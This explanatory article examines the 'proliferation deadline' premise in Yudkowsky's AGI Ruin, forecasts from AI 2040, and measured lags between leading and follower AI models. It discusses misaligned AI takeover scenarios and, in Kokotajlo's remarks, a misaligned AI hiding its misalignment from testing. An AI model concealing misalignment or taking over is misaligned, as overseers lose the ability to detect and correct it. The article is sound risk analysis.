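# The proliferation deadline in arguments for AI doom

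## What does the proliferation deadline say, and where does it come from?

The proliferation deadline is a premise in some arguments that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. The premise is that once one developer can build an AI capable of destroying humanity, several others will be able to do the same within about two years. Its best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The premise is only about how far AI developers lag behind one another. The arguments also rely on a separate premise that a powerful AI would turn against people.

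Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do at least the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, so that it does not turn against people. Researchers disagree widely about how hard this will be. Yudkowsky, at the pessimistic end, expects that anyone who builds a sufficiently powerful AI with present methods will fail to align it, and that everyone will then die. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, made that claim the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

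The main source for the deadline is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, an essay in 43 numbered items that he posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2022. His position is extreme, but he sets a low bar for success and does not think alignment is impossible. He would accept an AGI that carried out some decisive feat of engineering with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people. He supposes that people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. They could also work out the answers themselves with a century of unlimited retries, but he thinks they have neither the time nor the retries.

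Item 3 covers the lack of retries. The "first critical try" is the first use of an AI strong enough that an alignment failure would be fatal and nobody could correct it. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only once the system is dangerous, and he attributes most of the lethality to having to succeed on that first critical try. Others in the field are less worried. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that he expects people to see the problems coming. Shah accepts that there is some risk when AIs first become able to take over, but he thinks researchers can already work by trial and error on the underlying difficulties, such as overseeing systems more capable than their overseers.

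### Item 4 and its four parts

In item 4, Yudkowsky argues that humanity faces a time limit because it cannot simply decide against building AGI. The chips that train and run AI are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them. Two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, he writes, "5 other actors will have the capability to destroy the world". If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the time limit. Removing it would take a complete stop to progress in both hardware and software across the whole Earth (MIRI now campaigns for an international halt). He adds that a time limit with unlimited retries, or a single try with unlimited time, would each be a terrible challenge by historical standards, and he claims that people face both limits at once.

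Item 4 packs together several claims which could be true or false separately.

One claim is that the window, the time between when the first developer can build a dangerous AI and when the next developers can, lasts a couple of years at most.

Another is that there are several followers. A single rival could perhaps bargain or merge with the leader, but this is harder to arrange with five.

Yudkowsky also says that weaker and weaker actors, with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power, will become able to build AGI over time. The list of followers therefore keeps growing, from large companies to organisations that nobody would now count as contenders.

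The last claim is that at least one follower is careless. Item 4 is mostly about capability, and item 5 adds that one of the later actors will build the stronger system. Yudkowsky's evidence in 2022 was that the leaders of some large laboratories openly scorned talk of AGI safety, and his example was Facebook AI Research, Meta's AI laboratory. This carelessness does not require malice. In a September 2021 group chat, later published by MIRI, a participant objected that nobody wants an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky replied that many developers would be eager to build one anyway, because they would find it exciting or profitable and would not expect it to destroy anything.

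The number of followers matters because one careless follower is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose each follower has a one-in-five chance of running a dangerous AI recklessly, independently of the others. With five followers, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With fifteen, it is 0.8¹⁵, or under 4%. Real developers would not decide independently. A near-disaster at one company might frighten the rest, and an arms race might push them all forward together. But the calculation shows why the falling threshold probably matters more to the argument than the particular number five. If the number of capable actors stopped at five, their leaders could at least meet in one room. In a preface to the 2021 transcript, Yudkowsky concedes that some of the people at the top of the field, at DeepMind and Anthropic for instance, would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He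 is pessimistic about what happens once the technology has spread further than that.

### How exact is "two years"?

The deadline is not very precise. In items 5 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, Facebook AI Research destroys the world six months after the leader could have done so, and an "open-source collaborative" does it after a year if somebody manages to stop Facebook. Item 6 also gives a range of six months to three years. Later items return to two years. In the 2021 chat the figure is "3 months or 2 years", and when a participant summed up the argument as having the nearest competitor "at most N (<2) years behind", Yudkowsky did not dispute the number. He went on to picture DeepMind getting there first and another company following about a year later, perhaps one as cautious as Anthropic. By two years the technology would be reaching Facebook AI Research, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies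 stealing the code from one another.

Yudkowsky's three-month figure applies if the leader publishes its work as usual until it becomes obvious that the system will scale to AGI. By then almost all the ingredients are public, so a rival needs only a few more months.

Yudkowsky gives no calculation for any of these numbers, and "two years" is best read as a rough estimate, longer than a few weeks and shorter than a decade. His argument wouldn't change much if the true window were nine months or three years. A window of fifteen years would change the situation, at least for anyone who thinks careful work might solve alignment in that time.

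### What follows in items 5 to 7

Item 5 therefore rejects the idea of building only weak, safe systems. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but that building one does not stop a competitor from catching up and building something lethal.

In item 6, Yudkowsky concludes that the leader needs a "pivotal act", a single large action that uses AGI to stop anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His stock example is to "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy the world's AI chips. He says he does not advocate this and offers it as a slight overestimate of how much power the real action would need. In item 7, he argues that no *weak* pivotal act exists, because any system able to prevent every other AGI project on Earth would be powerful enough to be dangerous if its alignment failed.

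MIRI's glossary defines a pivotal act more broadly, as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a later forum post, objects that most people picked up the term from context after 2020 and never read the definition. The deadline is tied to the narrower sense, which is stopping other builders.

Specialists did not accept all of this. For *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of that team rated each of Yudkowsky's items. Item 4 was among those that divided them most, and item 6 among those they most rejected. They agreed that somebody has to end the period of danger, but not that a few actors must do it in a single unilateral act. One member thought worldwide cooperation very difficult but cooperation between Western laboratories feasible, and possibly sufficient. The ratings are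 weaker evidence about the deadline itself, because some of the eight worked from one-line summaries, and the summary of item 4, "The world can't just decide not to build AGI", mentioned neither two years nor five actors. Their comments suggest that they disagreed about how far people could cooperate, and they hardly discussed how quickly rivals would arrive.

### The earlier versions

In an older picture of AI catastrophe, one project builds one AI, which rapidly improves itself and gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reports this as a common description, though the people he heard it from thought the scenario very unrealistic. If it happened, the projects behind the leader would not matter much. They start to matter when the leader has a dangerous AI, or could have one, and holds it back because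 it is not yet safe to run at full strength.

Yudkowsky and MIRI wrote several texts about that situation in 2017, focusing on how much of a head start a careful leading project would need. In February, Yudkowsky made a deliberately modest claim in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. He compared a responsible project, which hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%, with a project that cuts every corner. If both have the same ideas and similar computing power, he argued, the responsible one will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. His main analogies were with engineering that has to work the first time, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch.

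A MIRI list from July, later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, describes what could take up that time. It imagines a company, "DeepAI", that could have its system improving itself within a year if it did not care about the consequences. Because it does care, it runs into problems that each take months of redesign or retraining to fix. For example, it wants alarms for certain kinds of thought, but the system's internal workings are too opaque for any alarm to classify, or it finds that the system's objectives are not the intended ones and has no way to redirect it. An introduction added for publication concludes that a safety-conscious group needs to reach AGI with more than a year's lead, and needs security good enough to keep that lead.

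The fullest treatment is Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017 and made public in 2022. An AI researcher had asked him what a good AGI project would look like. Three of his six requirements are about keeping others behind. The project must be able to keep its research secret. Its security must prevent "proliferation of code", or of other information that would let an outsider recreate the code within about a year. It must also have the money, talent and computing power to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious competitors. He rates a two-year lead "adequate" and calls a project with ten or more spare years unrealistic.

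These figures rest on Yudkowsky's expectation that the team would unavoidably spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet align well enough for even a minimal pivotal act. During that year, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. A leak of ideas alone would be nearly as bad, since he guessed that outsiders could then build an unaligned version with a tenth of the labour. This is about as close as the early writing comes to a derivation, but it covers only the time a careful team needs. He offered only his judgement on how long followers would take. In his account, followers also need not reinvent anything, since they could steal the code, which could cut the window to almost nothing.

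In December, MIRI (2017) made the idea part of a broader argument in the "strategic background" to its annual fundraising appeal, which introduced the phrase "acute risk period". This is the time during which AGI might cause an existential catastrophe and people have to make decisions under that pressure. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Such a future requires a stable period for reflection, which requires an end to the acute risk period, which in turn requires a technology able to end it. The most likely source of that technology is an aligned AGI only as capable as the job requires, built by a careful project with enough of a lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI also expected most approaches to AGI to need delays of several years if developers left alignment until afterwards, which makes a lead of one or two years look short. *Two clarifications about "Strategic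 Background"* later explained that this chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well, rather than MIRI's own plan of work.

The 2017 texts treat a lead of a year or two as something a well-run project might win through secrecy and resources, whereas *AGI Ruin* (2022), in item 4, treats two years as roughly the most time anyone will have.

### Proliferation and adoption

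The deadline is a claim only about proliferation, the spread of the ability to build a dangerous AI or to run a copy of one outside its developer's control. It is not about adoption, the uptake of AI by users and firms, such as hospitals that use it to read scans or insurers that let it handle claims. The word "diffusion", common in writing about AI, covers both processes, though they have little to do with each other.

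Nuclear technology shows the same split. The number of states able to make a bomb and the share of homes powered by reactors both measure how far the technology has spread, but you can't infer much about one from the other. So evidence that businesses are slow to change their habits does not by itself show that the second or fifth developer is far behind the first. It may be relevant to how much harm a latecomer's AI could do, or to how much money followers have to spend.

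Ordinary use of a closed model, which people can reach only through its developer, counts as adoption no matter how many people use it, because the developer can still restrict the model or switch it off. Someone with a stolen copy or an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) can remove the safeguards and keep running the model even if the developer objects.

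## How much of the case for catastrophe depends on the deadline?

Yudkowsky needs the deadline to explain why a careful developer can't build something harmless, or build nothing, and wait until somebody has solved alignment. His explanation, in items 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, has six steps. The comments in brackets apply to a hypothetical window of fifteen years instead of two.

1. Several followers will be able to build an AI capable of killing everyone within about two years of the leader. (This is the deadline itself, so a fifteen-year window makes it false.)
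2. At least one of those followers will run such an AI without having aligned it. (A long window leaves this standing. The careless follower arrives later, and governments have more time to restrain it.)
3. So the leader gains nothing by building only a weak, safe system, or by building a dangerous one and locking it away. (This fails while the window lasts. The leader can hold back and do research, with help from weaker AIs.)
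4. So the leader must stop every other builder before the followers arrive. (The urgency goes. Governments could try to negotiate limits first, and the leader might never have to act alone.)
5. Only an AI strong enough to be dangerous can do that. (The claim is about how much power the job takes, so the window has no direct bearing on it, except that slower methods become worth trying.)
6. So the alignment of a dangerous AI must work on the first critical try, and before the followers arrive. (Only the time limit fails. Whoever first runs a dangerous AI still cannot recover from a failure.)

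A long window therefore most weakens the middle of the argument, where Yudkowsky concludes that waiting is useless and that the leader has to act against its rivals. But if fifteen years passed and nobody had learned how to align an AI and no government had agreed to anything, the outcome would be the same as with a two-year window.

Yudkowsky's conclusion that only a dangerous AI could stop the others would follow if AI became dangerous before it became able to stop every rival, even if its abilities rose smoothly. Critics suspect him of assuming a sharp break between weak systems, which are safe but useless, and strong ones, which are useful but lethal, but his argument doesn't need one. To answer him, they would have to name something an AI could do before it became dangerous that would be enough to stop the others. A slow action, such as helping inspectors verify a treaty, would qualify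 only if the deadline left enough time for it to work.

Yudkowsky's case does not depend entirely on the deadline. He fears having only one try even with unlimited time, so he must think alignment could easily fail even if no other developer ever caught up. The single try and the time limit also make each other worse. Researchers would learn much faster if they could safely rerun a full-strength system, so the lack of retries is one reason alignment might take many years, which would make a short deadline more dangerous.

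### What stands without the deadline

Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, published a shorter list of worries in April 2023. He thought *AGI Ruin* spent too long on open technical problems, and he wanted to give the basics in ten points:

1. General intelligence is very powerful, and an AI that can do science as well as people will soon do it far better.
2. The danger is in the plans themselves. Almost any plan for a very ambitious goal works better if it also gathers resources and removes threats, and people are both a resource and a threat.
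3. Present methods produce systems whose plans resemble ones picked at random more than the plans a person would make.
4. Human decency depends on complicated machinery in the brain, which an AI will not acquire just because somebody raises it like a child.
5. AGI is probably not 50 or 150 years away, and could well be five or fifteen.
6. Nobody knows how to do alignment, and the field has not come much closer in ten years.
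7. Novel software that has to be safe usually fails in ways its builders did not expect.
8. Neither AI researchers nor the wider world take the problem seriously.
9. Developers cannot see much of what goes on inside their systems, and can mostly only train the outward behaviour.
10. Safe development seems to call for many specific abilities, such as checking what an AI is thinking about, and nobody has an obvious path to them.

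None of the ten points strictly needs the deadline. Bensinger mentions rivals only in the point about software, adding that the outlook is even worse if a developer has to make its system robust while outpacing many less careful competitors. A short window makes that problem worse but doesn't create it.

Other mentions of time mostly concern a different period. Bensinger writes that he would be outright optimistic if AGI were 200 years away, but that is time before the first dangerous AI, and the window opens only once that AI exists. He sees no clear path to the missing abilities even with unlimited time for some fairly concrete research programme, though he thinks unlimited time would be enough if researchers could keep thinking until they found a solution. This suggests that the problem is solvable but would take a very long time to solve.

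So someone could accept the whole list, reject the deadline, and still expect the first powerful AI to kill everyone. But they could not conclude that a developer who knows the danger has to build one anyway. Bensinger was only listing basics, so he may well believe in the deadline too. He also repeats Soares's argument that disaster can come by many separate routes, each sufficient on its own. If Soares is right, closing off one route with a longer window lowers the risk by less than one might hope.

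### Who would run the dangerous AI first?

If the leading AI developer takes the danger seriously but its followers don't, the case for catastrophe requires the deadline. Without the followers, the leader would not run anything dangerous until it had solved alignment, however long that took. Catastrophe can therefore come only from the followers, or from a gamble the leader takes to stop them.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Their alignment roadmap covers the case where no such agreement exists. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, they assume that a responsible company leads, that it will slow down for several months if necessary, and that competitors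 would overtake it within one to twelve months. They call misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" even if the company follows their plan.

Greenblatt and Larsen see four ways in which latecomers might still fail to produce a misaligned superintelligence. The leader might find a method of alignment that takes so few extra resources that competitors adopt it. The leader might get so far ahead that whatever they build later no longer matters. Governments might regulate them, or the leader might sabotage them. Yudkowsky's argument allows only for stopping the followers, which would be unnecessary if they adopted the leader's method. But Greenblatt and Larsen expect competitors in a hard race to refuse a method that takes many extra resources, and using one could also slow the leader until it lost its lead.

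If the leader is careless too, it runs an unaligned AI itself before the followers can, and the result is the same whether the window is six months or fifty years. The deadline can then matter only by giving the leader a motive to hurry, which depends more on the leader's beliefs than on the facts. A company that thinks a rival is three months behind will cut short its testing even if the rival is really two years behind. It may also hurry for reasons unrelated to rivals, and the eager developers Yudkowsky has in mind would not use an extra five years for alignment.

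Forecasters who have estimated the odds think something like this is the most likely course. *AI 2040* compares Plans A to D and Plan S, a complete shutdown. In Plan D, the leading projects race at nearly full speed and give safety a small share of their resources, at least 1%. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that all five *AI 2040* authors who gave estimates rated Plan D the most likely, at 25% to 50%. They gave 10% to 20% to Plan C, in which the leading company voluntarily uses part of its lead to work on safety. A wider lead would directly help the company in Plan C, but in Plan D it would help only if the leader noticed it and decided to slow down.

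Real companies probably fall between these extremes. Many of their leaders would like to be careful but feel they can't be because of competition. A longer window could matter a good deal to them if they believed it was real and investors and governments let them use it.

The length of the window hardly matters if alignment can't be solved in any practicable time. This is close to Soares's position, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes it. Soares calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts that its Plan A, the agreed slowdown, would work as written. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody can reach superintelligence safely with anything like modern methods and that everyone should back off. He hopes Plan A might turn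 up evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down altogether. For someone with this view, ten years are better than two mainly because they leave more time for a decision to stop.

A halt would then have to last, perhaps for decades. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives several reasons to expect that the time gained by a halt will run out. Treaties lapse, cheaters can use hidden chips, and better chips and algorithms may eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns. He wants the US and China to get what they need from their agreement within a decade or two. That is a very long extension by the standards of *AGI Ruin*, but it might be too short if alignment takes half a century.

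### An illustrative model

A simple formula makes these positions easier to compare. Its inputs are invented, so it shows how the factors combine but is not a forecast.

Chance of success = q × Φ(ln(W/m)/σ)

W is the window in years, and the formula assumes a careful leader who spends all of it on alignment. m is the median time that alignment needs, so there is an even chance that the work would take longer. Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The time term, which begins with Φ, is the chance that researchers finish before the followers arrive. q is the chance that the first critical try works, given that they had enough time.

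The remaining symbol, σ, measures uncertainty about the required time. With σ = 1, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the true time is within a factor of 2.7 of the median. If the median is two years, that range is about nine months to five and a half years.

Suppose m is two years and the window W is six months. Then W/m is 0.25, and its natural logarithm is about −1.39. About 8% of a bell curve lies below that value, so the time term is about 8%. The table gives the time term for other cases, before it is multiplied by q.

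| Median time alignment needs | Window of 6 months | Window of 2 years | Window of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 76% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 2 years | 8% | 50% | 95% |
| 30 years | about 0% | 0.3% | 14% |

The length of the window matters most to people of middling pessimism. Doubling it from two years to four raises the chance of finishing alignment in time by 26 percentage points for someone whose median estimate of the time needed is two years. It adds less than 2 points for an optimist who thinks alignment needs three months, because the work would almost certainly have been finished anyway, and less than 2 points for a pessimist who thinks it needs thirty years.

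However long the window is, the chance of survival cannot exceed q, the chance that the first critical try works. Suppose two people both think alignment needs two years. The first puts q at 90%, so extending the window from two years to ten raises their estimate of the chance of survival from 45% to 85%. The second puts q at 20%, so the same extension raises their estimate from 10% to 19%, and an endless window would raise it only to 20%.

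The formula also separates the two limits in Yudkowsky's claim. With one try and unlimited time, the time term is 100%, so the chance of success is q. With unlimited safe retries and a time limit, q is 100%, so the chance of success is the time term. He considers both situations terrible, which amounts to saying that both factors are low. He gives no numbers for them, but if each were 30%, the combined chance would be 9%. Removing the deadline would then raise the chance of success to 30%, and catastrophe would still be the more likely outcome.

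The model treats q as fixed, but researchers with more time could study more systems that are not yet lethal, which might improve the odds that the first critical try succeeds. Rohin Shah believes researchers can make progress on the underlying problems through trial and error. If he is right, extra time is worth more than the table suggests.

For a careless leader, W should be the time the leader spends on alignment. A company that spends ten weeks on alignment, when alignment needs about two years, has a time term of 1% whether its nearest follower is two or twenty years behind.

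The figures for pessimists also depend heavily on how sure they are. If σ is 2 instead of 1, a person with a thirty-year median should give a 29% chance, instead of 14%, that the work will be finished within a ten-year window. So a pessimist who is very unsure has a stronger reason to want more time than one who is confident that the work will take decades.

Nobody has measured m. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, discussed it in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks a few months would not be enough and alignment will probably take more than a year. Developers may have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design, and those delays add up. Safety measures may also add time, for instance by making training runs longer. A misaligned AI that understands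 its situation may hide its misalignment, so developers cannot rely on testing to reveal every failure.

Kokotajlo isn't sure that even a decade would be enough, and he thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. He finds a few years plausible with a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person. His estimate of m therefore depends on whether developers can first build AIs that are capable and honest enough to rely on for this research. Advocates of a long halt tend to expect that gaining the necessary understanding could take decades.

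### Published estimates

Forecasters have also estimated how much a slower, more careful approach would help. Their estimates are personal judgements, and they combine the effect of extra time with the effects of extra effort and cooperation.

Greenblatt published his estimates in October 2025 in "Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk", a post that ranks possible futures by how hard the world is trying. The head of the think tank CeSIA reports the figures in the 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will*. Plan D is roughly today's world, with maybe ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover in that world at about 45%. Under Plan A, a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown, he estimated 7%. By July 2026 he had raised his Plan A estimate to about 19% and left Plan D at 45%.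 On the new numbers, Plan A removes 58% of the risk under Plan D instead of 84%, and the larger reduction would take a nearly perfect version of the agreement.

Hamamoto reproduces a more detailed comparison by Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2040*. Lifland assumed that somebody attempts each plan from early 2029. He estimated the length of the "takeoff", the time between an AI that can fully automate coding and an AI that could take over the world.

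| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|
| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% |
| C: leading company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% |
| C+: domestic regulation buys extra time | about 1.5 years | 45% |
| B: US sabotages China's AI programme to widen its lead | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 72% |

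The length of takeoff is how long people have while AI is becoming dangerous, whereas the window is how far the followers are behind the leader. They are connected because a leader acting alone can stretch the takeoff only until a rival overtakes it.

More time goes with less risk in every row, but time can't be the whole explanation. The takeoff is only about five weeks longer under Plan C than under Plan D, yet the chance of avoiding takeover is 15 percentage points higher. Lifland presumably expects a company willing to give up part of its lead to do many other things better as well. The plans differ far more in effort than in time. He allows for 200 researcher-years of safety work under Plan D and a million under Plan A, which is 5,000 times as much, for a takeoff only six times as long.

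The illustrative model gives a rough check on this. If W is the length of takeoff, a median of 1.6 years and a q of 80% reproduce Lifland's figures for Plans D and A. The same curve gives only 28% for Plan C, compared with Lifland's 40%, and the difference is a crude measure of how much care helps apart from extra time. The curve also places Lifland among the moderately pessimistic, for whom a few extra years make a large difference. He says he is "very much not confident" in the exact estimates but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C or D.

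The co-authors' estimates of takeover risk in *AI 2040* differ most when time is short. For Plan D, they range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo). For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk at roughly 70% and Greenblatt at about 20%, although Larsen and Greenblatt wrote the roadmap for that situation together. For Plan A, the individual estimates all fall between 19% and 30%. Greenblatt's estimate drops from 45% under Plan D to about 20% under Plan C and about 19% under Plan A, which suggests that a careful leader provides nearly all of the benefit and that an international agreement adds very little. But these figures come from different parts of *AI 2040* with somewhat different assumptions, so the small difference between Plans C and A may not mean much.

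The estimates fit the pattern in the model. In Greenblatt's estimate, going from Plan D to Plan A improves the odds by at most 26 points, because he already gives a hurried developer a fair chance. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic and puts the improvement at 60 points or more. Soares is more pessimistic still, and doubts that Plan A would work at all unless it led to a shutdown.

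## How quickly have rivals matched the leading AI models?

Since 2020, researchers have many times measured the lag between ordinary models, which is the time from a capability's first appearance in any model to its appearance in a follower's. Nearly all the recent estimates fall between two and ten months. Nobody can measure the window itself until somebody has built a dangerous AI.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

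*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, an early study by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities in 2022, compared GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, with eight similar language models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, after 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried without success.

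The two figures differ so much partly because the developers faced different obstacles. DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, and Cottier thinks it mainly lacked the insight that such models were so useful. For most others, the main obstacles were computing power and then expertise. Waiting also made the job cheaper. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for the whole GPT-3 project and Meta about $6 million on its copy. He was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind in those two years came from a company with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning, or from such a company's partnership with a university or state body.

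GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of AI models for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates the index by combining the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks).

Lags have mostly been shorter since then. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each of three eras. Open models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the ChatGPT era. They matched o1-preview, which began the era of "reasoning" models, after 8.5 months, and Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of AI agents, after 4.8 months. The study concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are few for fitting a trend,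 and the result depends on which model starts each one. GPT-5.2, released within weeks of Opus 4.5, scored higher in the study's tests, and open models took six months to match it.

### Recent measurements

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best models by an average of three months. It repeated the exercise for January to May 2026 and found a lag of four months. For each day in that period, the researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Epoch's index has an arbitrary scale, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

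This test is lenient toward the followers. To allow for noise, Epoch recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and it counts an open model as having caught up if the model scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. The average difference in scores, 8 points, also suggests a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

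In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four months to 14, and the longest was the wait for a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. The average is longer than the three months for open models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that this comparison used a stricter rule, under which a Chinese model had to come within one point of the American score. Another is that Meta's Llama models kept the open-weight lag down until the middle of 2024, while Chinese developers were further behind.

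The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released in April 2026, and estimated that it lagged the leading models by about eight months. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and fixed the list before seeing any results. It then estimated each model's ability from which tasks the model solved, much as examiners can estimate a student's ability from questions of varying difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day before DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 460 points higher on the resulting scale. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

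Epoch's index also puts DeepSeek V4 Pro almost exactly level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so the two organisations agree about that model. Their headline figures differ partly because Epoch follows the best open model on each day, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the same week, scored slightly higher than V4 Pro.

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis posted on LessWrong, examines 17 benchmarks separately instead of merging them. It sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. From about 110 such crossings, it estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot download.

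### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. The LessWrong analysis measures a lag of 4.3 months, from o1-preview's release in September 2024 to January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same thresholds. Cloutier and colleagues compared the same two models on an average of several benchmarks and found R1 still 12 points short. They counted the gap as closed only when an improved version of R1 came out in May 2025, which gave a lag of 8.5 months.

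All these studies look backwards, measuring the age of the closed model that today's best open model can equal. The deadline depends on how long followers will take to match today's best model, which nobody can know until it happens. If followers are slowing down, the backward-looking lag will underestimate that wait. When Epoch published its comparison of the two countries, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

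The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measures each open model's lag on the day of its release, and his estimates are mostly two to six months. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, equalled a closed model that had come out 64 days earlier. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days by then. Release-day figures measure the lag when it is shortest, whereas Epoch averages it over every day.

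Training towards public tests probably makes the largest difference. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with one about eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 44% on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The LessWrong analysis suggests that some developers may have tuned their models to public benchmarks or let the questions get into the training data. It predicts an even longer lag on real work than on private tests, because the large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from customers.

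This is a reason to be cautious about announcements such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), a response to Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered its overall performance and estimated that it was at least four months behind the leading models, and probably six.

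Poor hosting may have the opposite effect and inflate the eight-to-ten-month figure. People who run private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer, so they often use other companies' servers, where faulty set-ups can make an open model perform slightly worse than it should. This is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented and checked that it could reproduce one of the developer's scores. A few private tests may also favour closed models for other reasons. For example, OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has access to most of its problems.

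Nearly all of these comparisons leave out leaders' unreleased models. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Chinese developers took about 21 months to pass it if we count from the end of training, rather than 14 from its release. Followers also hold models back before release, so the true lag was probably between the two. But a leader worried about danger will wait longer than a follower that isn't, and release dates will then make the follower look closer than it is.

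### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

The evidence conflicts on whether the gap is closing. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated in September 2026 that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks take people. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would mean that open models were catching up. The LessWrong analysis found that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. CAISI also found that American models were pulling away, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the gap looks roughly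 constant on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

By late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article said the Chinese lag might grow to nine months. At the start of September, the best open model had been only three points behind the leader. Better American models explain part of the change, but Artificial Analysis had also switched to a different set of tests in between, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones.

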